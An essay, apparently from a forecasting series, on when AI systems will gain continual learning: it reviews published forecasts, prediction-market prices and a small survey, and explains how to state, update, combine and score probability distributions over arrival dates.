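| 1.9 for one year, then the old pace | 30% | 3.9 | 19% | February 2032 |
| Half the old pace for two years, then 1.9 | 15% | 2.9 | 7% | August 2031 |

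The weighted average of the four chances is 41% by the end of 2029. If research kept its old pace throughout, the figure would be 8%, so most of this forecast depends on the speed-up. A reader who thinks the speed-up doesn't extend to new ideas can substitute 8% in the first three rows and get about 8% overall.

The table also shows why one date is not enough. If the speed-up fades, the chance by the end of 2029 is higher than under the coordinated slowdown, but the median is later, because fast research resumes when the slowdown ends.

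Each case needs a test that people can apply afterwards. "Research accelerates" could mean that METR, or another group with similar access, finds that a leading developer's models improved at least 1.5 times as fast in 2027 as before October 2025. "A coordinated slowdown" could mean that at least three leading developers publicly agree to limit training for six months or more and outside evaluators confirm it.

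These are forecasts of what will happen *if* a case occurs, which can differ from what the case would cause. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents involving very capable agents. Companies are more likely to pause when AI is advancing quickly, and continual learning may be closer then too. A forecaster who hears of a short pause could therefore reasonably raise the probability for 2029, even while believing that the pause itself delays continual learning by a few weeks.

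## What dates have been forecast, and how have they fared?

Much of the public argument about when AI will learn on the job goes back to an essay by Patel (2025), who put even odds on 2032. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic has since given the earliest date, 2026. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave one of the latest, about 2035. The forecasts below are for different events, and all came before METR reported on the pace of research at Anthropic.

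| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does | 50% by 2032 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | June 2025 | The same | 50% by the end of 2028 |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents overcome all their main faults, including the lack of continual learning, and can do an employee's work | About a decade |
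| Khoja | October 2025 | A released model scores above 95 for AGI, which takes more than half marks for memory storage | 50% by the end of 2028, 80% by the end of 2030 |
| Patel | December 2025 | Companies release something they call continual learning | Probably in 2026 |
| Patel | December 2025 | Continual learning reaches human level | Perhaps another 5 to 10 years |
| Sholto Douglas | December 2025 | Continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" | Probably in 2026 |
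| Zvi Mowshowitz | February 2026 | Skill files and context clearly turn out to be good enough | Within the year |
| Dario Amodei | February 2026 | A single model learns on the job | "Good chance" within one or two years |
| Dario Amodei | February 2026 | An AI video editor is as good after six months as a human one | About 50% within three years |

### Patel's video editor

Patel's example of learning on the job is an AI video editor that he hires for his podcast. After six months, it should understand his preferences, his channel and his audience as well as a human editor would. The test doesn't specify how the system stores what it learns. In February 2026 he made the test easier to apply by asking when he would have no preference between a human editor and an AI that had each worked with him for six months.

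An AI that learns well could still fail this test, because editing video also takes skill with images and software. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a reply to the essay that something other than learning holds models back on most useful tasks. The ability to learn might therefore arrive some time before an AI passes the test.

Patel based his date partly on the more than a hundred hours he had spent building language-model tools for his podcast. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at jobs such as tidying transcripts and finding good clips. His main complaint was that they did not improve with his feedback, whereas his human editors had improved by noticing small things themselves. By February 2026 he was giving models perhaps 7 out of 10 for finding clips. The improvement probably came from newer models, since he still had no way to coach them.

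He also saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into current models. A model might turn his feedback into practice problems and train on those, but he thought this sounded really hard. Even the idea behind o1, which looks simple in retrospect, took two years after GPT-4 to appear. But GPT-1 had come out only seven years before he wrote, so he thought another seven years could be enough.

Mowshowitz disputes the comparison with o1. He thinks most of those two years went into having the idea and committing to it, and that implementing it took about four months. He was inclined to bet against Patel and expect an earlier date. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gives a lot of weight to long timelines in general, but he thinks the lack of continual learning is the sort of limitation that lasts until somebody discovers "a magic trick".

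Greenblatt expected dramatic change at around the same date as Patel, but for different reasons. He thinks people learn at work mainly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, and that models could do the same through reinforcement learning. Current models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but both weaknesses are shrinking.

Greenblatt expects the second limitation, that models need more examples than people do, to last longer. By his estimate, a human brain does the equivalent of about 3 × 10²³ calculations in a lifetime, while AI training runs would soon use 10²⁷, enough for some 3,300 lifetimes. If a model learned as much from each example as a person does, with the same amount of computation, such a run would make it vastly superhuman. He therefore expects AI to take over AI research before it can learn from as few examples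 as the best people. Until then, models could compensate by practicing much more.

Patel's forecast is less sceptical than it sounds. He calls his probability distributions "super wide", and he expects the yearly chance of AGI to fall sharply after 2030, because developers cannot keep quadrupling their training compute every year. If the same applies to learning on the job, his forecast implies a chance of more than 40% that it arrives by the end of 2030. A constant hazard rate of 8.8% a year from mid-2025 would give 40% by then and 50% by the end of 2032, so if the rate drops after 2030, it must be higher before then to reach the same 50%.

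His later statements point to a similar or slightly later date. Five to ten years from the end of 2026 would be 2031 to 2036. In August, Patel (2026) gave no new date in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* and still wrote about continual learning as something in the future. Time passing without success should by itself lower his original figure a little. At the constant rate, 50% by the end of 2032 becomes 43% after 18 months, and the median moves to mid-2034. News of faster research could more than offset this.

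### Amodei's case that it is easier than it looks

The host of the Big Technology Podcast (2025) raised Patel's complaint with Dario Amodei in July 2025. Amodei first said that AI could transform the economy even if nobody ever solved continual learning. He said that ten million Nobel-level biologists who could never read a new textbook would still make a lot of breakthroughs.

He then gave reasons to expect a solution anyway. Models already learn within the context window, and he saw no reason in principle why a window could not hold 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. Reinforcement learning might also work in two loops, with an agent learning both within an episode of work and across many. Finally, reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, but turned out to need only reinforcement learning and room for the model to write things down.

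He concluded that continual learning is probably "not as difficult as it seems". According to the transcript, he said Anthropic had "maybe some evidence", which he did not describe. Transformer left out the "maybe" when it quoted him.

The comparison with reasoning is encouraging, but it is one case, and people tend to remember the obstacles that were overcome. Researchers demonstrated catastrophic forgetting in 1989 and are still trying to solve it. The prediction that models would handle 100 million words of context is also a long way from coming true, as Anthropic's flagship models can take in up to a million tokens, less than a hundredth of that amount.

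When Amodei appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Patel said that context windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but had then stayed in roughly the same range, and that users found models performed worse on very long texts. Amodei replied that developers have to train models on longer texts and find room in the chips' memory for the intermediate results, which he called engineering rather than research. Long contexts could still be too expensive for everyday use.

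By February 2026, Amodei saw a "good chance" that Anthropic would solve continual learning within a year or two. For the video editor, he guessed even odds within one to three years and at least 95% within ten. The two-year period ends in February 2028 and the three-year period in February 2029, so neither forecast has failed yet.

These are also forecasts of different things. The AI editor Amodei described would go through Patel's old interviews and edit history, read what viewers wrote, and question Patel and his staff. It would get most of what it needed from records, without spending six months in the job. Amodei pointed out that programmers rarely complain that Claude hasn't worked at their company for a year, because it can read the company's code. Patel answered that programming is unusual, since few other jobs have so much of what a worker needs to know in one place. If other jobs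 are more like programming than Patel thinks, an AI could pass his test by 2029 without any new way of learning.

Amodei and Patel also differ on the chance of success in later years if the early dates pass. Amodei's even odds within three years imply a 21% chance of success in each year that the problem remains unsolved. His 95% odds within ten years imply that this yearly chance rises to an average of 28% over the other seven. Patel, by contrast, expects progress to become harder after 2030. If nobody has solved the problem by then, Patel would have reason to move his date back a long way, and Amodei only a little.

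Amodei's record on other forecasts is mixed. In 2023 he told Patel that within three years people would struggle to distinguish an AI from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel says Amodei was right, but recalls expecting such a system to automate much of white-collar work. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by that September, and critics later said this had not happened even at Anthropic.

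### Karpathy's decade

In October 2025, Patel asked Karpathy on the Dwarkesh Podcast why people were not already giving their employees' work to AI agents. Karpathy answered, in a passage quoted on Willison's blog, that agents are not intelligent enough, cannot handle enough kinds of input, cannot use a computer properly and do not learn continually. He said it would take "about a decade to work through all of those issues".

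The decade is his estimate for the whole list, so it is only weak evidence of when continual learning alone will arrive. If he meant a 50% chance of fixing all four faults within ten years, and the faults are equally hard and independent, each would have an 84% chance of being fixed by then (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5). With a constant hazard rate, meaning that a fault not yet fixed is equally likely to be fixed in any year, the median date for each would be summer 2029. If continual learning is much harder than the other three, its median date is close to 2035.

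Patel asked Karpathy why he had said a decade rather than one year or fifty. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, paraphrases the answer as an intuitive average of 15 years of experience with predictions. This is a kind of base rate, but nobody else can check it. Mowshowitz thinks a decade "seems like an eternity".

Karpathy soon became much more positive about coding agents. The Decoder reports that he thought they had crossed a threshold in December 2025 and begun to change software engineering fundamentally. He did not give a new date for continual learning. In May 2026 he joined the Anthropic team that runs the first main stage of training, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). He therefore made his forecast before he changed his mind about coding agents and before he had access to Anthropic's unreleased work.

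### A survey of ten researchers

The LessWrong sequence on continual learning also surveyed AI safety researchers. Ten replied, one of whom asked that their answers not be published. Of the seven who estimated the chance that continual-learning agents would be in widespread use within three years, five put it below 50%, and three of those five put it below 30%. On each of the survey's three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart.

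One respondent gave widespread use a 40% chance, but would have given 65% for working prototypes, even if cost, reliability or security kept them from wide use. This implies a 62% chance (40/65) of widespread use once prototypes exist. Another respondent expected to wait 10 to 15 years.

The sample is too small and narrow to represent expert opinion. The team chose whom to ask, the named respondents were AI safety researchers and PhD students, and the team described the survey as fairly low-effort. Even if the seven had been a random sample of safety researchers, the share of all such researchers who would give an estimate below 50% could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 96%.

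The respondents may also have had different events in mind. In two comments, respondents took the definition to require weight updates, and another respondent thought it was not rigorous enough for a forecast. The team later changed the wording. So the survey is mainly useful for showing how much people who think about the subject disagree. The answer about prototypes also shows how much one person's forecast can change when the event being forecast changes.

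### Did continual learning arrive in 2026?

Douglas made his prediction on the No Priors podcast, according to gu-log's blog post *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026). No Priors released *The 2026 AI Forecast* on 19 December 2025. Douglas's original sentence included the word "probably", which both gu-log and Transformer left out. He did not say what would count as "satisfying".

On a loose reading, any lasting learning counts if users are happy with it. Assistants got better at this in 2026, helped by features such as the new version of ChatGPT's dreaming. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicted that this kind of memory would become "quite useful" over 2026 and 2027, which looks about right so far.

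But "solved" means more than "useful". On *Continual Learning Exam*, the best agent completed all five assignments in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, though factors other than poor memory could also explain this. Douglas was partly right on the loose reading. Someone who wants an assistant to remember a diet or a preferred file format might well be satisfied, but an employer who wants it to learn a job as a trainee does would not be.

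On a strict reading, the model has to change its weights as it works and learn a job about as well as a new employee. No publicly known product had done this by December 2026. Cursor and the start-up Trajectory come closer by retraining models on records of real use, but neither has shown that its model learns a customer's job as a person would. Google's "sleep" method was still at the research stage in October.

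People who work on the problem also treat it as unsolved. In August, Patel still thought that notes were not enough for AI to do whole jobs as well as people. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* is an interview with two researchers whose new company is trying to build models that never stop learning. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" but does not claim that today's language models have overcome it.

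The prediction failed on the strict reading, as far as anyone outside the laboratories can tell. One failure is weak evidence of how well Douglas forecasts, because if "probably" meant 70%, he should expect such predictions to be wrong three times in ten.

In 2025 he and his colleague Trenton Bricken also made a forecast that will be easier to judge. They told Patel that by the end of 2026 people should be able to ask an AI to do their taxes, and that it would collect the receipts, email people for missing invoices, ask about doubtful expenses and submit the form. Patel was sceptical, and gave even odds that in 2028 an AI could do this for his small business as well as a competent manager could in a week.

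In February 2026 Amodei said that scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months. He still considered computer use too unreliable, and thought this was one reason AI was not used more widely. People can test the tax forecast with their own receipts in the coming filing season.

Mowshowitz's forecast for 2026 has done about as well as Douglas's does when read loosely. Notes and skills have become more useful, but it is not yet clear that they are good enough, since Patel and others still think they aren't.

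### What laboratory staff know, and what they gain

Transformer reported that statements from Amodei and Douglas led some people online to wonder whether Anthropic's researchers knew something others didn't. Patel notes that Anthropic was using its Mythos model internally in February 2026 and released it in June, so its staff knew what it could do about four months before the public did. Amodei also said the company was working on continual learning and had several ideas, but the only one he described was longer context windows.

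Such knowledge helps most with forecasts a few months ahead. Suppose an outsider in December 2025 gave a 30% chance that Douglas had seen a nearly finished method. If he had, a public product within a year was 60% likely, and if he hadn't, 5% likely. After a year with no such product, the chance that he had seen one falls to

(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.15.

It should fall less if Anthropic might have kept the method to itself, which is possible because Amodei suggested in another interview in February that one way to make AI safe might be to prevent it from learning continually. Laboratory staff know little that would give them an advantage over a well-informed outsider in forecasting a date such as 2032.

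They also have reasons to sound optimistic. Their companies have to raise money for data centres, and Amodei described the commercial pressure on Anthropic as incredible. Continual learning would be especially profitable. Patel argues that changing provider would be like firing an employee with months of experience and training a new one, so providers could charge much more. Companies therefore have a motive to say that the feature is close, but also to build it. This is a reason to trust the stated dates a little less, but not to conclude that the technology is further away.

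A company's spending is another clue to what its leaders believe. Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic was not buying more computing power if he expected such capable AI within a year or two. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports his warning that a company whose growth forecasts are wrong by just a year could go bankrupt. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year. At that rate, a company that bought computing power to match next year's expected revenue would have ten times what it could afford if that revenue came a year late.

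Amodei says he is fairly confident about the technology but much less sure how soon the revenue will follow, which could take from one year to perhaps five. Cautious spending is consistent with that uncertainty, so it does not show that he privately doubts his dates, but he has not risked the company on them either.

Outsiders have interests too. Patel calls continual learning his "hobby horse", and Sutton and Javed need investors to believe that existing models cannot keep learning and that their own will. Karpathy made his forecast before he joined Anthropic. If he now gives an earlier date, the change could reflect what he has learned there, his employer's interests, or both.

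## How should a forecast show the spread of outcomes?

*The State Of LLMs 2025* (Raschka, 2025) lists "2027 Continual learning" among its expected developments. A reader can't tell from a date alone whether the forecaster would be surprised if continual learning arrived in 2029, or how seriously to take the possibility that it never arrives. Even a date with odds attached can mislead readers.

### A median in the quietest years

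Suppose a forecaster suspects that some laboratory already has a method that nearly works. If so, she expects a product by the end of 2028. If not, she thinks researchers will have to start again and will probably need until the mid-2030s. Out of 100 equally likely futures, she expects:

| Period | Futures in which continual learning arrives | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 40 | 40% |
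| 2029–2030 | 8 | 48% |
| 2031–2032 | 4 | 52% |
| 2033–2034 | 12 | 64% |
| 2035–2036 | 22 | 86% |
| Later or never | 14 | |

Her median is the end of 2031, in the middle of the two years when she thinks the technology is least likely to arrive. An employer who hears "2031" and plans for 2031 or 2032 has a 4% chance of being right. There is a 48% chance that the technology comes earlier and a 48% chance that it comes later or not at all. Combining a fast scenario with a slow one, as in the earlier mixture of a breakthrough and gradual progress, can easily produce two peaks like these.

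### Percentiles, a horizon and a form

She could instead give her 10th, 50th (median) and 90th percentiles, which are the dates by which she thinks the chance of arrival is 10%, 50% and 90%. If her probability is spread evenly within each period, these are mid-2027, the end of 2031 and some time after 2036. A regulator who needs early warning should look at the 10th percentile, and a company deciding whether to keep training junior staff should look at the 90th.

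The forecaster can't give a date for the 90th percentile without saying what happens after 2036, so she should also state the 14% probability of no arrival by then. This is more useful than guessing 2045 or 2060, and she doesn't have to decide how much of the 14% means "never".

Percentiles can still hide the two peaks. Another forecaster might assign a steady probability of 9% a year between mid-2027 and the end of 2031. His 10th and 50th percentiles would be almost the same as hers, but he would give only about 23% by the end of 2028, compared with her 40%. Listing the cumulative probability for several years shows the difference.

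The forecast should also give a separate probability for each form of learning, because product announcements often leave the form unclear. In autumn 2026, Meta introduced Active Memory, a feature that combines information from a user's conversations. According to Mint's *Meta launches Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full AI models*, the company says its new model beat rivals on a test of "memory construction and continual learning". Readers can't tell from the name or the score whether the memories are text or changes to the weights. If a forecast had given 60% to better text notes and 10% to changed weights, readers would at least know which one the forecaster expected.

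### Two prices on Manifold

Prediction markets offer ready-made probabilities, and two prices for different deadlines are enough to start a distribution. In March 2026 the price on Manifold implied a 25% chance that a leading model would have weight-based online learning by the end of 2026. In May the price on Manifold for the same event by the end of 2027 implied 57%. The difference, 32%, is the chance that it happens during 2027, which makes the hazard rate for that year

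(0.57 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.43.

The prices therefore imply a 43% chance that the event happens in 2027 if it hasn't happened sooner. No known product had qualified by December 2026, so anyone who trusts these figures should now use that estimate for 2027.

There are good reasons not to trust the prices in these two markets. Three people had traded in the first and 12 in the second, so the whole distribution rests on the opinions of at most 15 people. They were betting play money, which gives a well-informed person little reason to spend time correcting a bad price. One trader in the second market offered to bet 10,000 mana, the site's play currency, on NO at 50%, and someone asked for takers in the comments. In a market this small, one order of that size can hold the price in place for as long as it remains open.

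The prices also come from different months. By May, two more months had passed without a qualifying product, so the price for 2026 should have fallen. If it had dropped to 15%, the hazard rate for 2027 would be 0.42/0.85, or 49%. Using an older price for the second market changes the result much more. In December 2025, when the Manifold market had three traders and looser criteria, its price was 36%, which gives a hazard rate of only 15% when combined with the same 25%.

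The first market also gave different deadlines in its title and its text. If some traders used one deadline and some used the other, the 25% mixes two forecasts, and subtracting it from 57% has no clear meaning. The calculation is a good way to turn prices into a distribution, but these prices are weak evidence for any particular distribution.

### Updating when nothing happens

A forecast with a deadline should change even when there is no news. On 29 October 2025, Manifold put the chance of a major breakthrough in continual learning before 2027 at 40%. About 14 months remained. If the chance is the same in every month that the breakthrough hasn't happened yet, that monthly chance h satisfies

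(1 − h)^14 = 0.60, so h = 1 − 0.60^(1/14) = 0.036.

The probability should then fall slowly at first and faster near the end:

| Months left | Chance of a breakthrough before the deadline |
|---|---|
| 14 | 40% |
| 10 | 31% |
| 7 | 23% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 1 | 3.6% |

A trader who still gave 40% at the start of December 2026 would have to believe that a breakthrough was more than ten times as likely in that month as in a typical earlier one. Traders in small markets may not lower the price as time passes without a breakthrough. The price on Manifold was also 40% in mid-September 2025, and without any news it should have fallen to 37% by late October. Good news may have offset the fall, but with only 12 traders it is just as likely that nobody updated the price.

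Judging whether there has been silence takes some care. In November 2026, a study of a model that edited its own weights made headlines. The Rio Times found no independent replication by November 26, and each of the three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made one that broke it. The market requires wide acceptance, so this result was far from enough to settle it.

The hazard rate need not be constant either. A method first published in mid-December could hardly win wide acceptance by New Year, so the true chance for the last month was probably below 3.6%. Delays can also shift probability to later periods. At the end of November, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January at the earliest. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on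 AI*. Someone forecasting a public feature from Anthropic should lower the hazard rate for the winter and raise it for later in 2027, because a delayed product usually still comes out.

When nothing arrives, a forecast's median can move back by more than the time that has passed. If there is still no product by the end of 2028, the forecaster whose forecast has two peaks must discard the 40 futures in her first row. Half of the remaining 60 have an arrival by about July 2035, which becomes her new median. The median has moved back three and a half years in two years. Her assumptions are the same, but the years without a product have nearly ruled out her fast scenario.

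### Medians with a condition attached

Some published medians apply only if the event happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey about artificial general intelligence from April and May 2026. The experts include leading AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies. Most of the superforecasters earned that title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a US intelligence forecasting tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

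The institute asked about a system on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happened, the median expert's forecast for when was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

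To remove the assumption, multiply each probability by 0.8:

| Year | Chance by then if AGI arrives before 2100 | Chance by then overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% about halfway between 2050 and 2065, in 2057 or 2058. The headline "experts expect AGI by 2050" therefore puts even odds seven or eight years too early. This correction is approximate because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median date. If the chance of arrival before 2100 had been 45%, the conditional median could still have been 2050, but the overall chance would not have reached 50% this century.

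Continual learning could arrive decades before a system that beats professionals at everything, so these dates are not forecasts of it. The panel may also be too cautious about nearer events. Its median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

A forecast can also be conditional on how people behave. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives dates on the assumption that developers go as fast as is technically feasible. Pauses and delayed releases break that assumption, so anyone who expects them would need later dates.

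### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

When forecasters disagree, readers often want one combined forecast. Suppose Ana thinks continual learning is equally likely to arrive at any time from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030, and Ben thinks the same of 2035 to 2038. There are two obvious ways to combine their forecasts.

The first is to average their probabilities for each date t:

F(t) = [F_Ana(t) + F_Ben(t)] / 2.

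By the end of 2030 Ana is at 100% and Ben at 0%, so the average is 50%. It stays there until 2035 and then rises to 100%. The second way is to average their dates for each percentile p:

t(p) = [t_Ana(p) + t_Ben(p)] / 2.

Ana and Ben's median dates are the ends of 2028 and 2036, which average to the end of 2032. Averaging every percentile this way gives a combined forecast spread evenly from 2031 to 2034. That forecast gives a 100% chance that continual learning will arrive in those years, when both Ana and Ben consider it impossible.

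Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, call averaging probabilities "vertical" and averaging percentiles "horizontal", after the directions on a graph of the cumulative distributions. Both methods give the same average date, but horizontal averaging gives a narrower spread whenever the two differ. This can be an advantage, because if several forecasters are each about right but differ a little on the date, averaging their probabilities makes the combined forecast too wide. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* found that averaging percentiles gave better forecasts of economic growth and inflation.

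The method did much worse in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022). The paper used 49 studies in which experts had also answered questions from their own field whose answers were known. Cooke could therefore test whether the truth fell inside the stated ranges about as often as it should have. Averaged percentiles failed this test in 28 studies, and averaged probabilities failed it in two. The width of a percentile average doesn't depend on how far apart the experts' forecasts are. If Ben moved his whole forecast to 2055–2058, averaging dates would still give a spread of four years, now from 2041 to 2044.

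Taylor and Meng propose averaging forecast distributions at an angle between vertical (averaging probabilities) and horizontal (averaging quantiles), using past data to set the angle. Cooke got good results by giving more weight to experts who had done well on test questions. Neither method is much use for continual learning yet, because hardly any forecasts about it have resolved.

Disagreement about continual learning is more like Ana and Ben's than like a small difference over next year's inflation, so averaging probabilities is safer. This method also works when forecasters doubt that the event will ever happen. Epoch AI compared AI timelines and found medians of 2052 for Ajeya Cotra's model and later than 2100 for Davidson's. A forecaster can't average these medians because the second isn't a specific year, but can still average the two models' probabilities for 2040 or 2060.

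Forecasts can also be combined with a geometric mean. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post about one forecasting group's dates, recommends it for waiting times, arguing that people are as likely to guess half the true wait as twice it. Waits of two and eight years then combine to √(2 × 8) = 4 years instead of 5. Some people also take the geometric mean of odds. If one expert says 1% and another says 10%, this gives about 3.2% instead of 5.5%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* favors the ordinary average for someone who trusts both experts and can't tell which is right. Defenders of the geometric mean of odds reply that it gives the same result whether the experts' forecasts are updated on new evidence before or after they are combined.

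For most purposes, showing the original numbers matters more than choosing between 3.2% and 5.5%. In the survey of safety researchers, answers to one question were 70 percentage points apart. The average of 10% and 80% is 45%, which describes neither person's view, so a combined forecast should always be shown with the range.

### Scoring forecasts afterwards

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, and for the rules below a lower number is better. The simplest is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The log score is −ln(p) if the event happened and −ln(1 − p) if it didn't. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes that meteorologists also call the log score the ignorance score.

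Consider the market that gave 40% to a breakthrough before 2027, alongside two invented rivals who gave 10% and 1%:

| Forecast | Brier, no breakthrough | Brier, breakthrough | Log, no breakthrough | Log, breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The Brier score and the log score differ mainly in how much they penalize confident mistakes. If a breakthrough happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance instead of 10% gets a Brier score only 0.17 higher, but a log score twice as high. A forecaster who gave it 0% gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite log score. The log score therefore suits cases in which wrongly dismissing a possibility would do great harm, while the Brier score penalizes a single careless answer less.

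Both rules are proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, say that such rules encourage careful and honest forecasts. Suppose someone believes the chance is 40%. If they report it, their expected Brier score is

0.4 × (0.4 − 1)² + 0.6 × (0.4 − 0)² = 0.24.

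If a forecaster believes an event has a 40% chance of happening, and forecasts are scored by the squared distance between forecast and outcome, reporting 40% gives the best (lowest) expected score, 0.24. Reporting 20% would give 0.28, and reporting 0% would give 0.40. A rule that used the plain distance would not be proper, because the forecaster would score better by claiming certainty. Reporting 40% would then have an expected score of 0.48, and reporting 0% would have 0.40.

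A forecast of a date needs a rule that covers the whole distribution. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

CRPS = ∫ [F(t) − A(t)]² dt,

where F(t) is the forecast probability of arrival by time t, and A(t) is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. As scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules* explains, this is the Brier score added up over every possible threshold. With one threshold at the end of each year, the sum is easy to do by hand. The first example in the section on vocabulary gave cumulative probabilities of 20%, 40%, 55% and 64% for the ends of 2027 to 2030. If continual learning arrives in 2029, the score is

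0.20² + 0.40² + (1 − 0.55)² + (1 − 0.64)² = 0.53.

Someone who had said "2027" would score 2, because they would be completely wrong at the ends of 2027 and 2028. Someone who had said "2029" would score 0. Under the CRPS, a precise forecast scores well if it is right, but a single date scores about one point worse for every year it is off.

The same rule, under which lower scores are better, can also compare two ways of combining Ana's and Ben's forecasts. If continual learning arrives in 2028, their averaged probabilities score 2.4 and their averaged dates score 3.9. If it arrives in 2032, the averaged probabilities score 1.7 and the averaged dates score 0.4. Averaging dates does better when the truth lies between the two forecasters, but worse when one of them was right.

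Scoring can start before the event happens, because the term for 2027 is known at the end of 2027. But all the yearly terms depend on a single arrival date, so even a very good score could be luck. Judging a forecaster requires many separate questions, preferably including some that resolve soon.

### A filled-in template

The entries below are invented to illustrate the format. They are for the test suggested earlier, in which an assistant works with one customer for 60 days.

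| Part of the forecast | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Event | An assistant on public sale completes 80% of new tasks of a kind it failed on the first day, and loses at most two points on unrelated tests. Any form of storage counts |
| Date of forecast | December 2026 |
| Probability by the end of each year | 2027: 12%. 2028: 25%. 2029: 37%. 2030: 47%. 2032: 61%. 2036: 78% |
| 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles | Late 2027, mid-2031, after 2036 |
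| No arrival by the end of 2036 | 22% |
| Median if it arrives by the end of 2036 | Early 2030 |
| Form of the first system to pass by the end of 2036 | External memory alone: 40%. Memory and an adapter for each customer: 23%. Memory and frequent retraining of shared weights: 10%. Weights that change as the model reads: 5% |
| Main condition | By the end of 2029, 50% if AI research stays at least 1.5 times as fast as before October 2025, and 24% if not. Both cases are equally likely |
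| Update if nothing arrives by the end of 2028 | 16% for 2029, with the median moving to spring 2033 |
| Scoring | Brier score at the end of each listed year, added together |

The entries must be consistent. Averaging the 50% and the 24% gives the 37% listed for 2029, and the 16% is the 12% chance of arrival in 2029 divided by the 75% chance of no arrival before then. The probabilities of the four forms add up to 78%, the chance of arrival by the end of 2036, because only one system can be first.

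An employer can use the probabilities by year and ignore the forms. A regulator whose approval covers one set of weights would add the probabilities of the last three forms and get 38%. The chance that some system with changing weights passes the test by the end of 2036 is at least that high, since one could also pass after a note-keeping assistant had already passed.
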